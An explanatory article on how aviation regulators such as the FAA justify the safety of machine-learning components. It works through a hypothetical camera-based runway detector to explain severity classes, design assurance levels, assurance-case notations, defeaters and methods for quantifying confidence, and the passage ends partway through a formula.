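# Safety assurance: how the risk of a new technology is justified as acceptable, and why airborne AI lacks a method

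## What safety assurance means and what an aircraft maker must show

Safety assurance means justifying, with evidence and argument, the claim that a system's risks are acceptable. In civil aviation, a company that wants to sell a new airliner, or new equipment for one, must show a government regulator that the design meets the safety rules before the aircraft may carry passengers. In the United States, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA developed its methods for mechanical parts, then electronics, then software that engineers write line by line. Those methods are poorly suited to machine learning, in which software acquires its behaviour from example data.

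A hypothetical manufacturer wants to sell a runway detector that it believes is safe. A camera in the aircraft's nose sends images to a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands of numerical weights that its developers set by training it on pictures of runways. The network marks the runway in each image, a computer calculates the aircraft's position relative to it, and the autopilot uses that position to land the aircraft.

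### The FAA's definition

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, defines safety assurance as "all the activities and artifacts" that provide "sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable". Artifacts are records of the work, such as requirements, analyses, test results and reviews. The roadmap also states that the industry "lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI".

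The designer must justify to the regulator that the risk is acceptable. An applicant shows compliance with the rules, and the FAA makes a finding on what the applicant has shown. The FAA insists that machine learning does not change this. The designer and developer remain responsible, so the agency avoids talk of trust in AI and denies that an AI system can be a copilot.

Section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised, sets out what the designer must justify for airliners and other large aeroplanes. Equipment that matters to safety must perform as intended in the conditions in which the aeroplane operates, and the more harmful a failure condition is, the less likely it must be. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other people that a failure or an error contributes to. For example, an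 autopilot steering the aeroplane beside the runway is a failure condition, and a cracked camera lens is one possible cause.

It is hard to say what counts as "sufficient". Natasha Neogi of NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, addressed this at an FAA technical meeting on machine learning. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, Neogi (2024) adapted an answer from a 2007 National Research Council report on dependable software. The applicant needs explicit claims, including the level of assurance claimed and the assumptions behind it. It also needs concrete evidence, usually a mix of testing, analysis and appeals to the development process. Finally, it needs developers with the expertise to know best practice and depart from it only with reason. This answer describes what a good justification contains but doesn't specify how much evidence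 is enough, and Neogi presented determining that for machine learning as a goal still to be reached.

### Being safe and being shown to be safe

Assurance concerns what people have good reason to believe about a design when they must decide whether to approve it. The runway detector might fly for thirty years without misplacing a runway, but nobody knows that when its maker applies for approval. A regulator who turns down a system that is in fact safe has therefore not necessarily made an error. A design can also pass every review and still contain a mistake that no reviewer noticed.

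The detector's safety also depends on the system it is used in. Neogi points out that this is true of machine-learning components in general, which may be safe in one system and unsafe in another. A misplaced runway is a nuisance to an alert pilot in clear air, but the same network could cause a crash in an uncrewed freighter in fog. Testing the network alone would therefore complete only the first of the three checks in Neogi's scheme, that the component meets its specification. The scheme also checks that the assumptions about the component's surroundings hold, and that the specification and assumptions together yield the safety property wanted of the whole system.

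### What "acceptable" can mean

A regulator can set a maximum rate per flight hour for a harmful event and require the applicant to show that the design stays below it. The advantage is that the limit is set before the design exists, so nobody can adjust it afterwards to suit the product.

A different idea, best known from British safety law, is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The applicant must keep reducing the risk until the next step would cost far more than it gains. US aircraft rules contain no general duty of this kind, but they come close to it for latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur, such as a dead backup sensor. Under the FAA's 2024 rule, a designer must eliminate significant latent failures "as far as practical" and otherwise keep the time they can go undetected short. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024),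 suggests that the failure rate multiplied by the hours between checks should not exceed 1/1000. A monitor that fails once in 100,000 hours could then go 100 hours unchecked. If meeting this limit would require intrusive maintenance at the airport gate, where mistakes are more likely, the applicant may argue for a longer interval so that the work can be done in a workshop.

An applicant can also justify a design as acceptable by showing that it is equivalent to one regulators have already accepted. For failure conditions of intermediate severity, the FAA will usually accept a similar system's good service record if the applicant lists the differences and explains why the older record applies. For the most severe conditions in a complex system, the applicant must show that the two systems are similar in every relevant attribute, including the installation, and that the older design itself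 complies.

The runway detector can hardly use this last route, because the most similar approved system, a radio receiver that follows a landing beam sent from the ground, does the same job by wholly different means. There is also no official figure for how reliably pilots see the runway that the detector could be compared with, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to flight crew errors.

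### The severity classes and the origin of one in a billion

The airliner rules rely mainly on the numerical approach. The table lists the five severity classes with the probabilities from the FAA's guidance. The last column gives the design assurance level (DAL), which grades the rigour of development.

| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
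|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | Order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | Remote | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, an overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
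| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

Some of the lines between classes are conventions. When the FAA consulted on the 2024 rule, Canada's aviation authority argued that a failure condition involving even one death should count as catastrophic. The FAA declined, citing its long-standing practice, industry standards and the need to match the European definition.

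The term "extremely improbable" came before the number attached to it. It means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of the type. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of a type each fly 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of occurrences of one catastrophic failure condition is 0.06, which is consistent with that definition.

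The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶. They estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, so they set a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ for all such causes combined. Adding up every hazard to check the total was laborious, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the 10⁻⁷, which is 10⁻⁹. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

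The aviation magazine Vertical's *understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts instead from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per ten million hours, and in this account regulators set the ceiling at one per ten million to improve on it. In the FAA's account, the ceiling matched the safety record of the time. Both calculations rest on two round guesses, the one-tenth share and the hundred catastrophic failure conditions per design. A design with three hundred such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total risk.

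The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed using numbers, engineering judgement and fail-safe design together have proved acceptably safe in service, not because of how the number was derived. The service record is a better reason than the arithmetic, but it comes from the kinds of technology that have been designed this way so far, so it lends less support to a new kind.

The agency also does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can happen. No single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. Designers have to assume that any one part will fail on any flight, an instruction already in the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988).

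Two rules for calculating risk make the limit harder to meet for a system that works only during landing. First, the FAA does not let an applicant spread the detector's risk over a ten-hour flight on which it is active for three minutes. For a failure condition tied to one phase of flight, the limit applies per flight, so the detector would have to meet roughly one in a billion per landing. Second, a maker that wants approval for landing in fog should normally set the probability of fog at 1, rather than lower the calculated risk because fog is rare, since the aircraft is designed for that condition.

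### From a function to an assurance level

Two industry documents from the engineering society SAE International describe the usual way to determine, from an aircraft's functions, how rigorously engineers must develop each part. *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), known as ARP4754B, covers the development process. *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), known as ARP4761A, covers the safety analysis done alongside it. According to *ARP4754B Explained*, a guide from the engineering software vendor Jama Software, the current revisions keep the general principles for assigning assurance levels in ARP4754B but move the detailed steps to ARP4761A.

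The work starts from the functions the aircraft has to perform, such as "guide the aircraft to the runway". Aircraft-level failure conditions do not depend on how engineers implement a function, so at this stage it makes no difference whether a radio receiver or a neural network will do the guiding.

The next step is the functional hazard assessment, in which engineers and pilots ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. If the runway detector loses the runway at 300 feet and alerts the crew, they climb away and try again. That is perhaps a minor or a major failure condition, depending on how busy they already are. If the detector places the runway forty metres to the left of the real one in thick fog and gives no alert, the failure condition is catastrophic, because the crew has nothing to check the detector against and the aircraft touches down on grass or among buildings.

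The worst failure condition sets the level for the function, so guidance in fog gets DAL A. The maker could seek a lower level by limiting the detector to clear daylight with a pilot watching the runway. It might then argue that the condition is less severe because the pilot would notice the offset and take over. The FAA allows credit for such crew action, but the applicant must verify that pilots will recognise the problem and can be expected to act in time, and crew action may not replace proper design. Limiting where and when a system operates can therefore lower the level it needs, but the limit then becomes an assumption on which the whole justification depends.

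Engineers then divide the function among the camera, the image processor, the software that holds the network, and the flight control computer. Each of these items receives its own level, based on what its incorrect behaviour could do to the function. If an independent source of position could catch the detector's mistakes, the standards may allow a lower level for some items, within restrictions. Analysts draw fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure condition back to the combinations of events that could cause it. At the end of the project, they check that the finished design meets the targets set at the start.

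### Why software has no failure probability

A fault tree for the detector has numerical failure rates for only some of its basic events. The camera has one, but the software has a development assurance level (DAL) instead.

Hardware parts wear and crack, and with enough of them in service, engineers can measure failure rates, which they can then multiply and add. Software does not wear out. Given the same inputs and internal state, an ordinary program does what it did on the day it was delivered, so if it does the wrong thing, the mistake was already in the requirements, the design or the code. The FAA's terms reflect this difference. A failure is an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended, while an error is a mistake in development, which may cause failures but is not itself a failure.

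In principle, there is a probability that a flight will encounter inputs that expose a software error, but it is very hard to estimate. It depends on where the errors are and how often flights will encounter them, and developers don't know where the remaining errors are because they remove the ones they find. Duplication also helps less with software than with valves, since two computers running the same program will produce the same error at the same moment.

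Engineers can test every state of a simple system, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible or impractical for a complex one. It allows development assurance instead, which is planned and systematic work to substantiate, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors. The severity of the possible effects determines the development assurance level (DAL), which specifies how rigorous that work must be. For software, the FAA recognises an industry standard, DO-178, that sets out the activities. A DAL expresses how rigorously people have looked for errors. It does not convert into a probability, so DAL A does not mean a probability of 10⁻⁹.

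The runway detector does not fit neatly into this scheme. Its weights do not wear out, so its wrong answers count as errors. Yet the developers of a neural network accept some share of wrong answers on test images and try to show that the share is small, rather than finding and correcting each one. That share looks more like a failure rate. But unlike failures from cracked solder, these mistakes are not independent. The same image produces the same wrong answer every time, and successive images from one foggy approach are similar, so a network that misreads one is likely to misread the next.

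The FAA considers the method for assigning a DAL a usable starting point for AI of this kind, but considers the existing guidance for software and complex hardware inadequate. Designers cannot trace thousands of learned weights back to requirements as the guidance calls for. So the detector's maker can establish by ordinary analysis that the product needs DAL A, but there is no agreed set of activities for showing that it meets that level.

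### How regulators admit a technology that the rules did not foresee

This is not a ban, because Section 25.1309 sets the required result and leaves the method open. An applicant's method of showing that a design meets a rule is called its means of compliance. The FAA describes its own guidance as one acceptable means among others that an applicant may propose. The applicant needs the regulator to agree to its method, preferably before spending much money.

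When the question is how to show compliance, the company and the FAA settle it in an issue paper, an FAA document that records the question and its resolution for one project. The detector's maker might propose a certain quantity and variety of test images together with a backup system, and the issue paper would record whether the FAA accepts that. In 2024 the FAA reported that it was already handling AI projects this way. An issue paper can be fitted closely to one product, but the next company has to negotiate again. The FAA concedes that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing products to market.

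Existing rules sometimes don't cover a design feature because nobody foresaw it. The FAA can then write a special condition, which it defines as a rule of particular applicability for a novel or unusual design feature. A special condition is as binding as any other rule, but applies only to the design in question. If the FAA decided that no existing rule dealt with a network that misreads an unfamiliar type of runway, it could write a special condition for the detector alone.

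The remaining case is a design that does not comply with a rule as written but is just as safe. For example, if a rule on landing guidance assumed a radio signal from the ground, a camera could not comply. Its maker could instead ask for a finding of an equivalent level of safety, arguing that other features of the design compensate for the departure.

The 2024 rule shows how special conditions can slowly become general rules. Modern flight controls can reduce the loads on a wing in gusts, so designers can count on them when sizing the structure. If the control system fails, the wing may meet loads that the system was meant to prevent. The older rules did not deal with this adequately, so for more than twenty years the FAA wrote special conditions for one aircraft programme after another. European regulators put equivalent criteria into their general rules in 2005. The FAA did so in 2024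 with a new section, 25.302. One reason it gave was that the special conditions had proven satisfactory in use.

The FAA expects the existing rules on systems and equipment to be adequate for AI that is trained before use and then left unchanged, as they were when software first entered aircraft designs. It leaves open whether some features will need special conditions or new rules. If the FAA is right, the law can stay as it is, but the detector still lacks an agreed means of compliance.

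### The safety continuum

Society accepts more risk from some aircraft than from others, and the FAA calls this range of accepted risk the safety continuum. Scheduled passenger service is at the strict end, and experimental aircraft and small drones are at the lenient end. An aircraft's place on the continuum also affects the DAL its systems need. A system whose malfunction could lead to loss of control would ordinarily need DAL A on an airliner, but the FAA says DAL D may be appropriate on a small uncrewed aircraft.

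Small aircraft may have to meet the same safety target as airliners. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency planned to apply the airliner figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour to one category of small electric vertical-takeoff aircraft because they would carry passengers over crowded areas.

The FAA wants companies to start where the requirements are most lenient, and with functions whose failure would have minor consequences. The maker of the runway detector could fly it on a drone, then on an experimental aeroplane, then as an advisory display for pilots, long before it guided an airliner. This is a sensible way to learn which assurance methods work, but it does much less to show that the airliner's detector is safe. A drone flies lower and slower, uses a different camera and lands at different places, so an applicant who relied on the drone's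 record would have to explain why it applied despite those differences.

### Learned and learning AI

The discussion so far has assumed that the detector the FAA assesses is the same one that flies. With machine learning, whether that is true depends on a design choice. The FAA uses "learned AI" for a system that developers train beforehand and that stays fixed in operation, and "learning AI" for one that keeps changing in service.

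With learned AI, assurance can take place during design, as it does for other equipment. The maker may record images from every landing and use them to train a better version, but each new version must go through assurance before it flies, and the cost limits how often the maker can update the network. Changes in the world may also affect a fixed network. If airports adopted a new pattern of runway lights, for example, the detector might do worse even though its weights had not changed. The FAA would deal with this under the existing programme for overseeing the safety of aircraft in service.

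A learning detector would adjust its weights after each landing, so five hundred aircraft would soon carry five hundred different detectors, none of them the one the FAA had examined. No regulator could assess every version, so the justification would have to cover the learning process itself and show that nothing the detector might learn in service could make it unsafe. The FAA suggests that this may require new regulations, for instance for active performance monitoring or repeated certification, and treats such systems as a lower-priority research topic. The FAA's web page on the subject, *Technical Discipline*, is more categorical and rules out relying on traditional design assurance for machine learning that keeps improving a system during its operating life.

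## How an argument joins the evidence to the claim of safety

Suppose the maker of the runway detector freezes its network and sends the FAA a test report showing that the network placed the runway correctly in 99.8% of 50,000 images. Even if the figure is accurate, it may not show that anyone should let the detector land an aircraft. It could support a claim about those images, about the airports where the maker took them, or about every runway the aircraft will use. The broader the claim, the more support it needs beyond the figure. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, point out that something is evidence only because somebody has cited it in support of a claim.

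An argument explains how the evidence supports the claim of safety. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues write in *Combining Software Evidence* that putting the argument in writing helps developers work out which evidence they need and helps reviewers judge whether the evidence as a whole meets the requirements. Without an argument, a maker can deliver thousands of pages of results and leave the regulator to guess what each result is meant to show.

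### Toulmin's parts of an argument

Writers on assurance arguments draw mainly on the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) how people justify claims outside mathematics. In his scheme, the claim is what someone wants others to accept, here that the detector in service will place the runway within ten metres of its true position. The grounds are the facts offered in support, such as the test result. The warrant is the general rule that permits the step from grounds to claim, here that a network will do about as well in service as it does on images sampled from the conditions of service. The backing is the reason to accept that rule, here statistical theory and records of how the maker chose its images. A qualifier states how strongly the claim holds ("on at least 99% of approaches"), and a rebuttal is a circumstance in which the warrant would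 fail, such as fresh snow or a replacement camera with a different lens.

People usually state the claim and the grounds but leave the warrant unspoken, which does little harm when everybody accepts the warrant. Engineers who break a few bolts can infer the strength of the rest of the batch, because physical properties vary smoothly from one bolt to the next. Neogi contrasts this with machine learning, where limited testing gives no compelling evidence of behaviour under all conditions. So the maker and the regulator could agree on every test result and still disagree about the warrant.

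### Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence

Companies once wrote their safety arguments as ordinary prose. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) explains that prose can be ambiguous and badly organised, and that people who have to agree on an argument may each understand it differently. Engineers therefore developed ways of drawing arguments as diagrams.

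Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, is the most popular notation for these arguments. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) sets out its main symbols. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which describes how a goal follows from its sub-goals. A circle holds a reference to evidence, called a solution. Other symbols record context (what a term means or where a claim applies), assumptions and justifications.

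Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the London safety consultancy Adelard, has only the three elements in its name. The argument element explains why the sub-claims or evidence are enough to support the claim above them, so Toulmin's warrant has a fixed place in the diagram. GSN has a symbol for this justification, but the author can leave it out and just name a strategy, such as "argue over each hazard". *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) reports that safety-critical industries favour CAE for its simplicity and traceability. It also reports that growing complexity has moved people towards formats such as GSN, which allow richer links between elements but are harder to check.

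Researchers use GSN far more than other notations. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) reviewed 51 studies of security arguments and found that 27 used GSN, nine used CAE and six used text. However, Graydon and Holloway consider the precise meaning of GSN's context element unclear. This matters for the detector because that element would normally contain the detector's operational design domain.

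### Leaving the argument implicit or stating it

A standard such as DO-178C, the current one for airborne software, lists the objectives developers must meet. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, counts 71 objectives for software at DAL A, 33 of which need an independent check, and 26 at DAL D (Rushby, 2017). An applicant shows that it has met each objective for its software's level. The people who wrote the standard reasoned about how these objectives lead to safe software, and the applicant need not repeat that reasoning.

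This is efficient while the technology stays much the same. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway describe how applicants under such a standard negotiate with the authority over how to meet the objectives, since the objectives are already settled. For a new technology, nobody has settled the objectives, so the applicant also has to propose and justify them.

An assurance case uses an argument to join the evidence to the claim of safety. NCC Group (2024), which now owns Adelard, defines it as a documented body of evidence that gives a "convincing and valid argument" that a system is dependable enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Graydon and Holloway trace the approach to a British committee on safety at work in the 1970s. The committee found that detailed rules encouraged firms to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect.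 Britain began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their controls, and later extended this requirement to offshore oil platforms and railways.

An obvious weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them want approval. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for this, and critics often cite the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft lost in 2006 despite having one. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying research has shown that it is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to produce a case free of confirmation bias.

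### An argument for the runway detector

The detector's maker might start with a modest use. Its top claim would be that the detector is acceptably safe for guiding the aeroplane to touchdown by day, in visibility of at least five kilometres, at forty listed airports, with a pilot watching the runway. All figures in this example are invented.

The claim is made precise by its context, which consists of the operational design domain and the safety assessment. The operational design domain further limits the claim to paved, snow-free runways and to aircraft carrying a particular model of camera. The safety assessment defines "acceptably safe". The maker has classed an unannounced sideways error of more than ten metres as a major failure condition, on the grounds that the pilot will see it and take over. The permitted rate is therefore on the order of one in 100,000 landings.

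The maker then divides the top claim into sub-claims. Its strategy is to argue separately about what the detector must do, whether it does so, what happens when it fails, and whether the system in use is the one that was tested.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover every way a wrong or missing runway position could endanger the landing | Functional hazard assessment, reviewed by outside pilots and engineers | The reviewers know how such landings go wrong |
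| Within the operational design domain, the network places the runway within ten metres or reports that it sees none | Results from 4,000 recorded approaches, on images that the developers kept out of training | The recorded approaches resemble those in service |
| When the network is wrong by more than ten metres, a comparison with satellite position or the pilot catches the error in time | Tests of the comparison and simulator trials with pilots | The checks work as well on the approaches that mislead the network as on others |
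| Every aircraft carries the network that the maker tested | Checks of the stored weights and tests on the flight computer | Production cameras match the test camera |
| Crews use the detector only within the operational design domain | An automatic lock at unlisted airports and limits in the flight manual | Airport visibility reports are accurate |

Unlike the test report, the table shows that the whole numerical case depends on the assumption in the third row. Four thousand approaches are far too few to establish an error rate of one in 100,000, so the second sub-claim cannot support the top claim alone. Suppose the trials support a rate of about one error in 1,000 approaches, and the checks miss one error in 100. Multiplying the two gives one missed error in 100,000 approaches, which meets the limit. This multiplication relies on the assumption that whatever misleads the network leaves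 the checks unaffected, but a low sun could dazzle the camera and the pilot together.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in the argument, the evidence for it, or the inference from that evidence to the claim. A reviewer of the detector's case could raise all three kinds.

The test images may not have been new to the network. A camera records many frames on each approach. If the developers shuffled the frames before dividing them into training and test sets, the network would have been trained on images taken a fraction of a second before the ones in the test. To answer this defeater, the maker would have to keep whole flights out of training, retrain the network and repeat the test, preferably on approaches flown in other months.

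An average over forty airports can also hide a high error rate at one of them. Suppose each airport contributed 100 approaches, and the network twice misplaced the pale concrete runway at one airport in dry country. The overall error rate from that cause is one in 2,000, which looks tolerable, but passengers bound for that airport face a rate of one in fifty. The average is correct, but it doesn't justify the conclusion that the risk is tolerable at every airport. The maker would need to set a limit for each airport and type of lighting, with enough approaches to test each limit, or it could take the airport off the list.

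During the trials, the network once marked a parallel taxiway as the runway. This error counts directly against the claim and may recur at any airport with a similar layout, so it should not be recorded merely as one error in 4,000. The maker should find the cause and show, for each such airport, that the comparison with satellite position rejects a "runway" more than a hundred metres from the real one.

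The last defeater is that the pilot may not notice an offset after two hundred uneventful landings. Simulator trials could test this by introducing an offset without warning late in a long session. If too many pilots took over late, the failure condition would be more severe than major, and the permitted error rate and the DAL would have to change. The maker would then need to write a new argument instead of repairing this one.

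Real cases are much larger than this example. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes two industrial cases, one with 317 elements for a car's adaptive cruise control and one with 506 for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One defeater for the CERN case is that it relies entirely on one set of monitors to detect lost beam particles and assumes that their warnings always come in time. A language model produced this defeater and 170 others for the two cases, and human reviewers scored the parts of each from 0 (absent) to 2 (specific and reasonable). The scores indicate how well the defeaters were expressed, but not whether the model missed an important one.

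No procedure guarantees a complete list of defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024), which also used language models to look for them, says the search depends on experts' judgement, experience and creativity. Checklists of past problems help somewhat. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, but it had only six published safety arguments to draw on. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording who or what took part in the search, including their expertise, so that later reviewers can see which kinds of doubt nobody was equipped to raise. For the detector, a record listing five software engineers and no airline pilot would show that the search may have missed problems a pilot would notice.

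### The Overarching Properties

An assurance case can have any top claim, and a regulator facing a new technology may not know which claims to ask for. In December 2015, the FAA brought specialists together to look for a small set of properties that would be enough to justify approving any airborne system. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains the three they settled on.

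Intent means that "the defined intended behavior is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior". Desired behaviour is everything the stakeholders need the product to do or avoid, including what the safety assessment and the regulations require. Defined intended behaviour is the written record of those needs, usually a set of requirements.

Correctness means that the implementation, the hardware or software for which the applicant seeks approval, is correct with respect to that record "under foreseeable operating conditions". These include normal conditions and all known abnormal ones.

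Under innocuity, any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require must have "no unacceptable impact", meaning no impact that compromises the safety assessment.

Holloway explains the logic with an imaginary oracle that is never wrong. If the oracle confirmed that an automated landing system had all three properties, a regulator could approve it without knowing how its makers built it. Real regulators have no oracle, so they face two questions: whether the three properties are sufficient, and how anyone can know that a product has them. Holloway treats sufficiency as an assumption that nobody has yet demonstrated conclusively. To address the second question, the working group first tried to write evaluation criteria, but case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in them, and the group turned to explicit arguments. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing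 Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a guide to such arguments.

All three properties are difficult for the runway detector. Intent requires someone to write down what counts as a runway, but no list of requirements captures everything in the training images. Neogi lists as an open question whether anyone can extract a usable specification from a dataset. Correctness requires the maker to account for the accepted share of wrong answers.

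Innocuity is harder still, because engineers must be able to tell the required parts of a product from the rest. Holloway includes the property because makers reuse components that have functions the new product does not need, and because developers' design decisions introduce behaviour that no stakeholder asked for. In conventional software, engineers can find the surplus function, study it and show that it does no harm. In the detector, the weights that locate runways also produce some output for a motorway, a river or a lens smeared with de-icing fluid. No stakeholder asked for those outputs, but engineers cannot single out the weights responsible and remove them.

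Holloway informally sums up the purpose of innocuity as "do no harm". A maker could trivially satisfy the wording of the property, but defeat this purpose, by arguing that every weight helps to find runways and so the network has no surplus parts. Daw and Holloway read the property more broadly. Where the possible inputs have no clear boundary, they want the assurance case to explain, under innocuity, how the system stays safe on inputs outside the tested range.

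Innocuity can sometimes be established before intent and correctness, though. Daw and Holloway cite a neural network that monitored the health of a battery in a flight recorder's backup power supply. Its assessors established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because the data were not representative enough. This was probably because the study treated the monitor as a DAL D item. When a wrong output can do little damage, an applicant can show that unplanned outputs are harmless without identifying them all. The runway detector's output, by contrast, steers the aircraft, as it would in the runway-alignment system to which an FAA-sponsored study has since applied the properties.

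### What Assurance 2.0 and AMLAS add

Assurance 2.0 is a stricter way of building and judging assurance cases. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set it out in a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), and have developed it since. It limits a case to a handful of standard kinds of argument step, each of which may have a sideclaim stating the conditions under which the step is sound. For the detector, "the recorded approaches resemble those in service" would become a sideclaim that needs its own support. In a looser notation, it might be left as an unsupported assumption.

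The standard of acceptance is also higher. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. Authors must therefore search systematically for defeaters and record how they answered each one, as safety engineers already do with hazards. The manifesto also suggests building a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. It recommends these measures partly because outside reviewers, the usual defence against confirmation bias, tend to arrive late in the project.

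Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, also separate what a test measured from what it means. "The network was right on 99.8% of the test images" is a measured claim, and "the network will be right in service" is a useful one. To judge how well the measurement E discriminates between the useful claim C being true and being false, they recommend a confirmation measure such as

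log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ].

Suppose the detector's test images came from the same flights as its training images. A good network might pass with probability, say, 0.95, and a bad one that had memorised those flights with probability 0.80. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.2, and its logarithm to base 10 is 0.07, so passing the test is almost no evidence that the network is good. If the test used new flights and a bad network had only a 0.05 chance of passing, the ratio would be 19 and the logarithm about 1.3, even if the test score was 99.8% in both cases.

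AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at York published in 2021, is more specific about content. It has six stages: defining the scope of the assurance, setting safety requirements for the model, managing data, and training, verifying and deploying the model. Each stage comes with a list of documents to produce and a GSN pattern, a ready-made argument with blanks for the project's claims and evidence.

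For the detector, AMLAS would turn the system-level requirement to stay within ten metres into requirements on the network's performance and its robustness to things like glare. It would then set requirements on the data, such as images that cover every listed airport at every hour of daylight. The people who verify the network would use data that its developers had never seen, which would answer the defeater about near-copies in advance. The method applies mainly to models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, so it suits learned AI. It sets out which claims the maker needs to support, but the project team still has to decide how many images at dusk are enough.

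### Attempts to measure confidence

Rushby gives a practical reason for putting a number on confidence in an argument. If the 71 objectives of DAL A make a compelling case, the 26 objectives of DAL D must make a weaker one, and it would be useful to know how much weaker. Researchers have proposed many ways of calculating this confidence. Typically, an assessor scores each item of evidence, and a formula carries the scores up the diagram to the top claim.

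Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined twelve such techniques. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which calculate the probability of one statement from the probabilities of those it depends on. Six used methods related to Dempster–Shafer theory, which scores belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately, and one used weighted averages. The researchers reproduced the published examples where they could, then altered them and checked whether the results still made sense. They found counterexamples to nine techniques. Two of the other three had no reproducible example, and the third's example was unsuitable for this test.

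One counterexample involves a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence for each hazard, the technique gave the safety claim a score of 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard terrible, with a score of 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.90 for insufficiency. The safety claim's score fell only to 0.765, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. Next they merged nineteen of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence about it, and the score fell to 0.079. The way an analyst divides up the hazards should not affect the score this much.

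In another example, 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete led to 89.5% confidence in safety. Cutting confidence in the list to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only to 86.4%. Someone who thinks the hazard list is almost certainly incomplete should not be 86% sure that the system is safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these failures come from using one calculation for several purposes. In Assurance 2.0, assessors calculate confidence only after they have resolved the defeaters and judged the argument logically sound. The hazard with terrible evidence would halt the assessment before any averaging. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the sideclaim, which in the hazard-list example is that the list is complete. The sub-claims there had a combined confidence of 90%, so 85% confidence in completeness gives 76.5% confidence in safety. If confidence in completeness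 were only 0.1% and assessors still did the calculation, the result would be below 0.1%.

They have also changed how they calculate confidence. Their earlier method multiplied confidence in all the sub-claims, so twenty independent sub-claims at 95% each gave only 36% for the parent claim. The new method uses different formulas depending on why the author divided the claim. It takes a weighted average for sub-claims that cover separate parts of a problem, while different kinds of evidence about the same problem can raise confidence. They call the objection about arbitrary division of hazards contrived. If someone splits one test campaign into ten, each part deserves less confidence than the whole did.

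The reply deals with the most embarrassing results, but it relies heavily on assessors to notice that the evidence for one hazard is bad before they apply the formula. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas, like most others, are not very sensitive to one weak sub-claim among many. Graydon and Holloway's main demand was for experiments to test whether different analysts get similar results from the same argument, whether equally good arguments for one system score alike, and whether low scores go with more accidents. A better formula would not replace those experiments. It would also need inputs, and Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for them.

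Rough numbers can still be informative. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the risk R when the argument itself may be wrong:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

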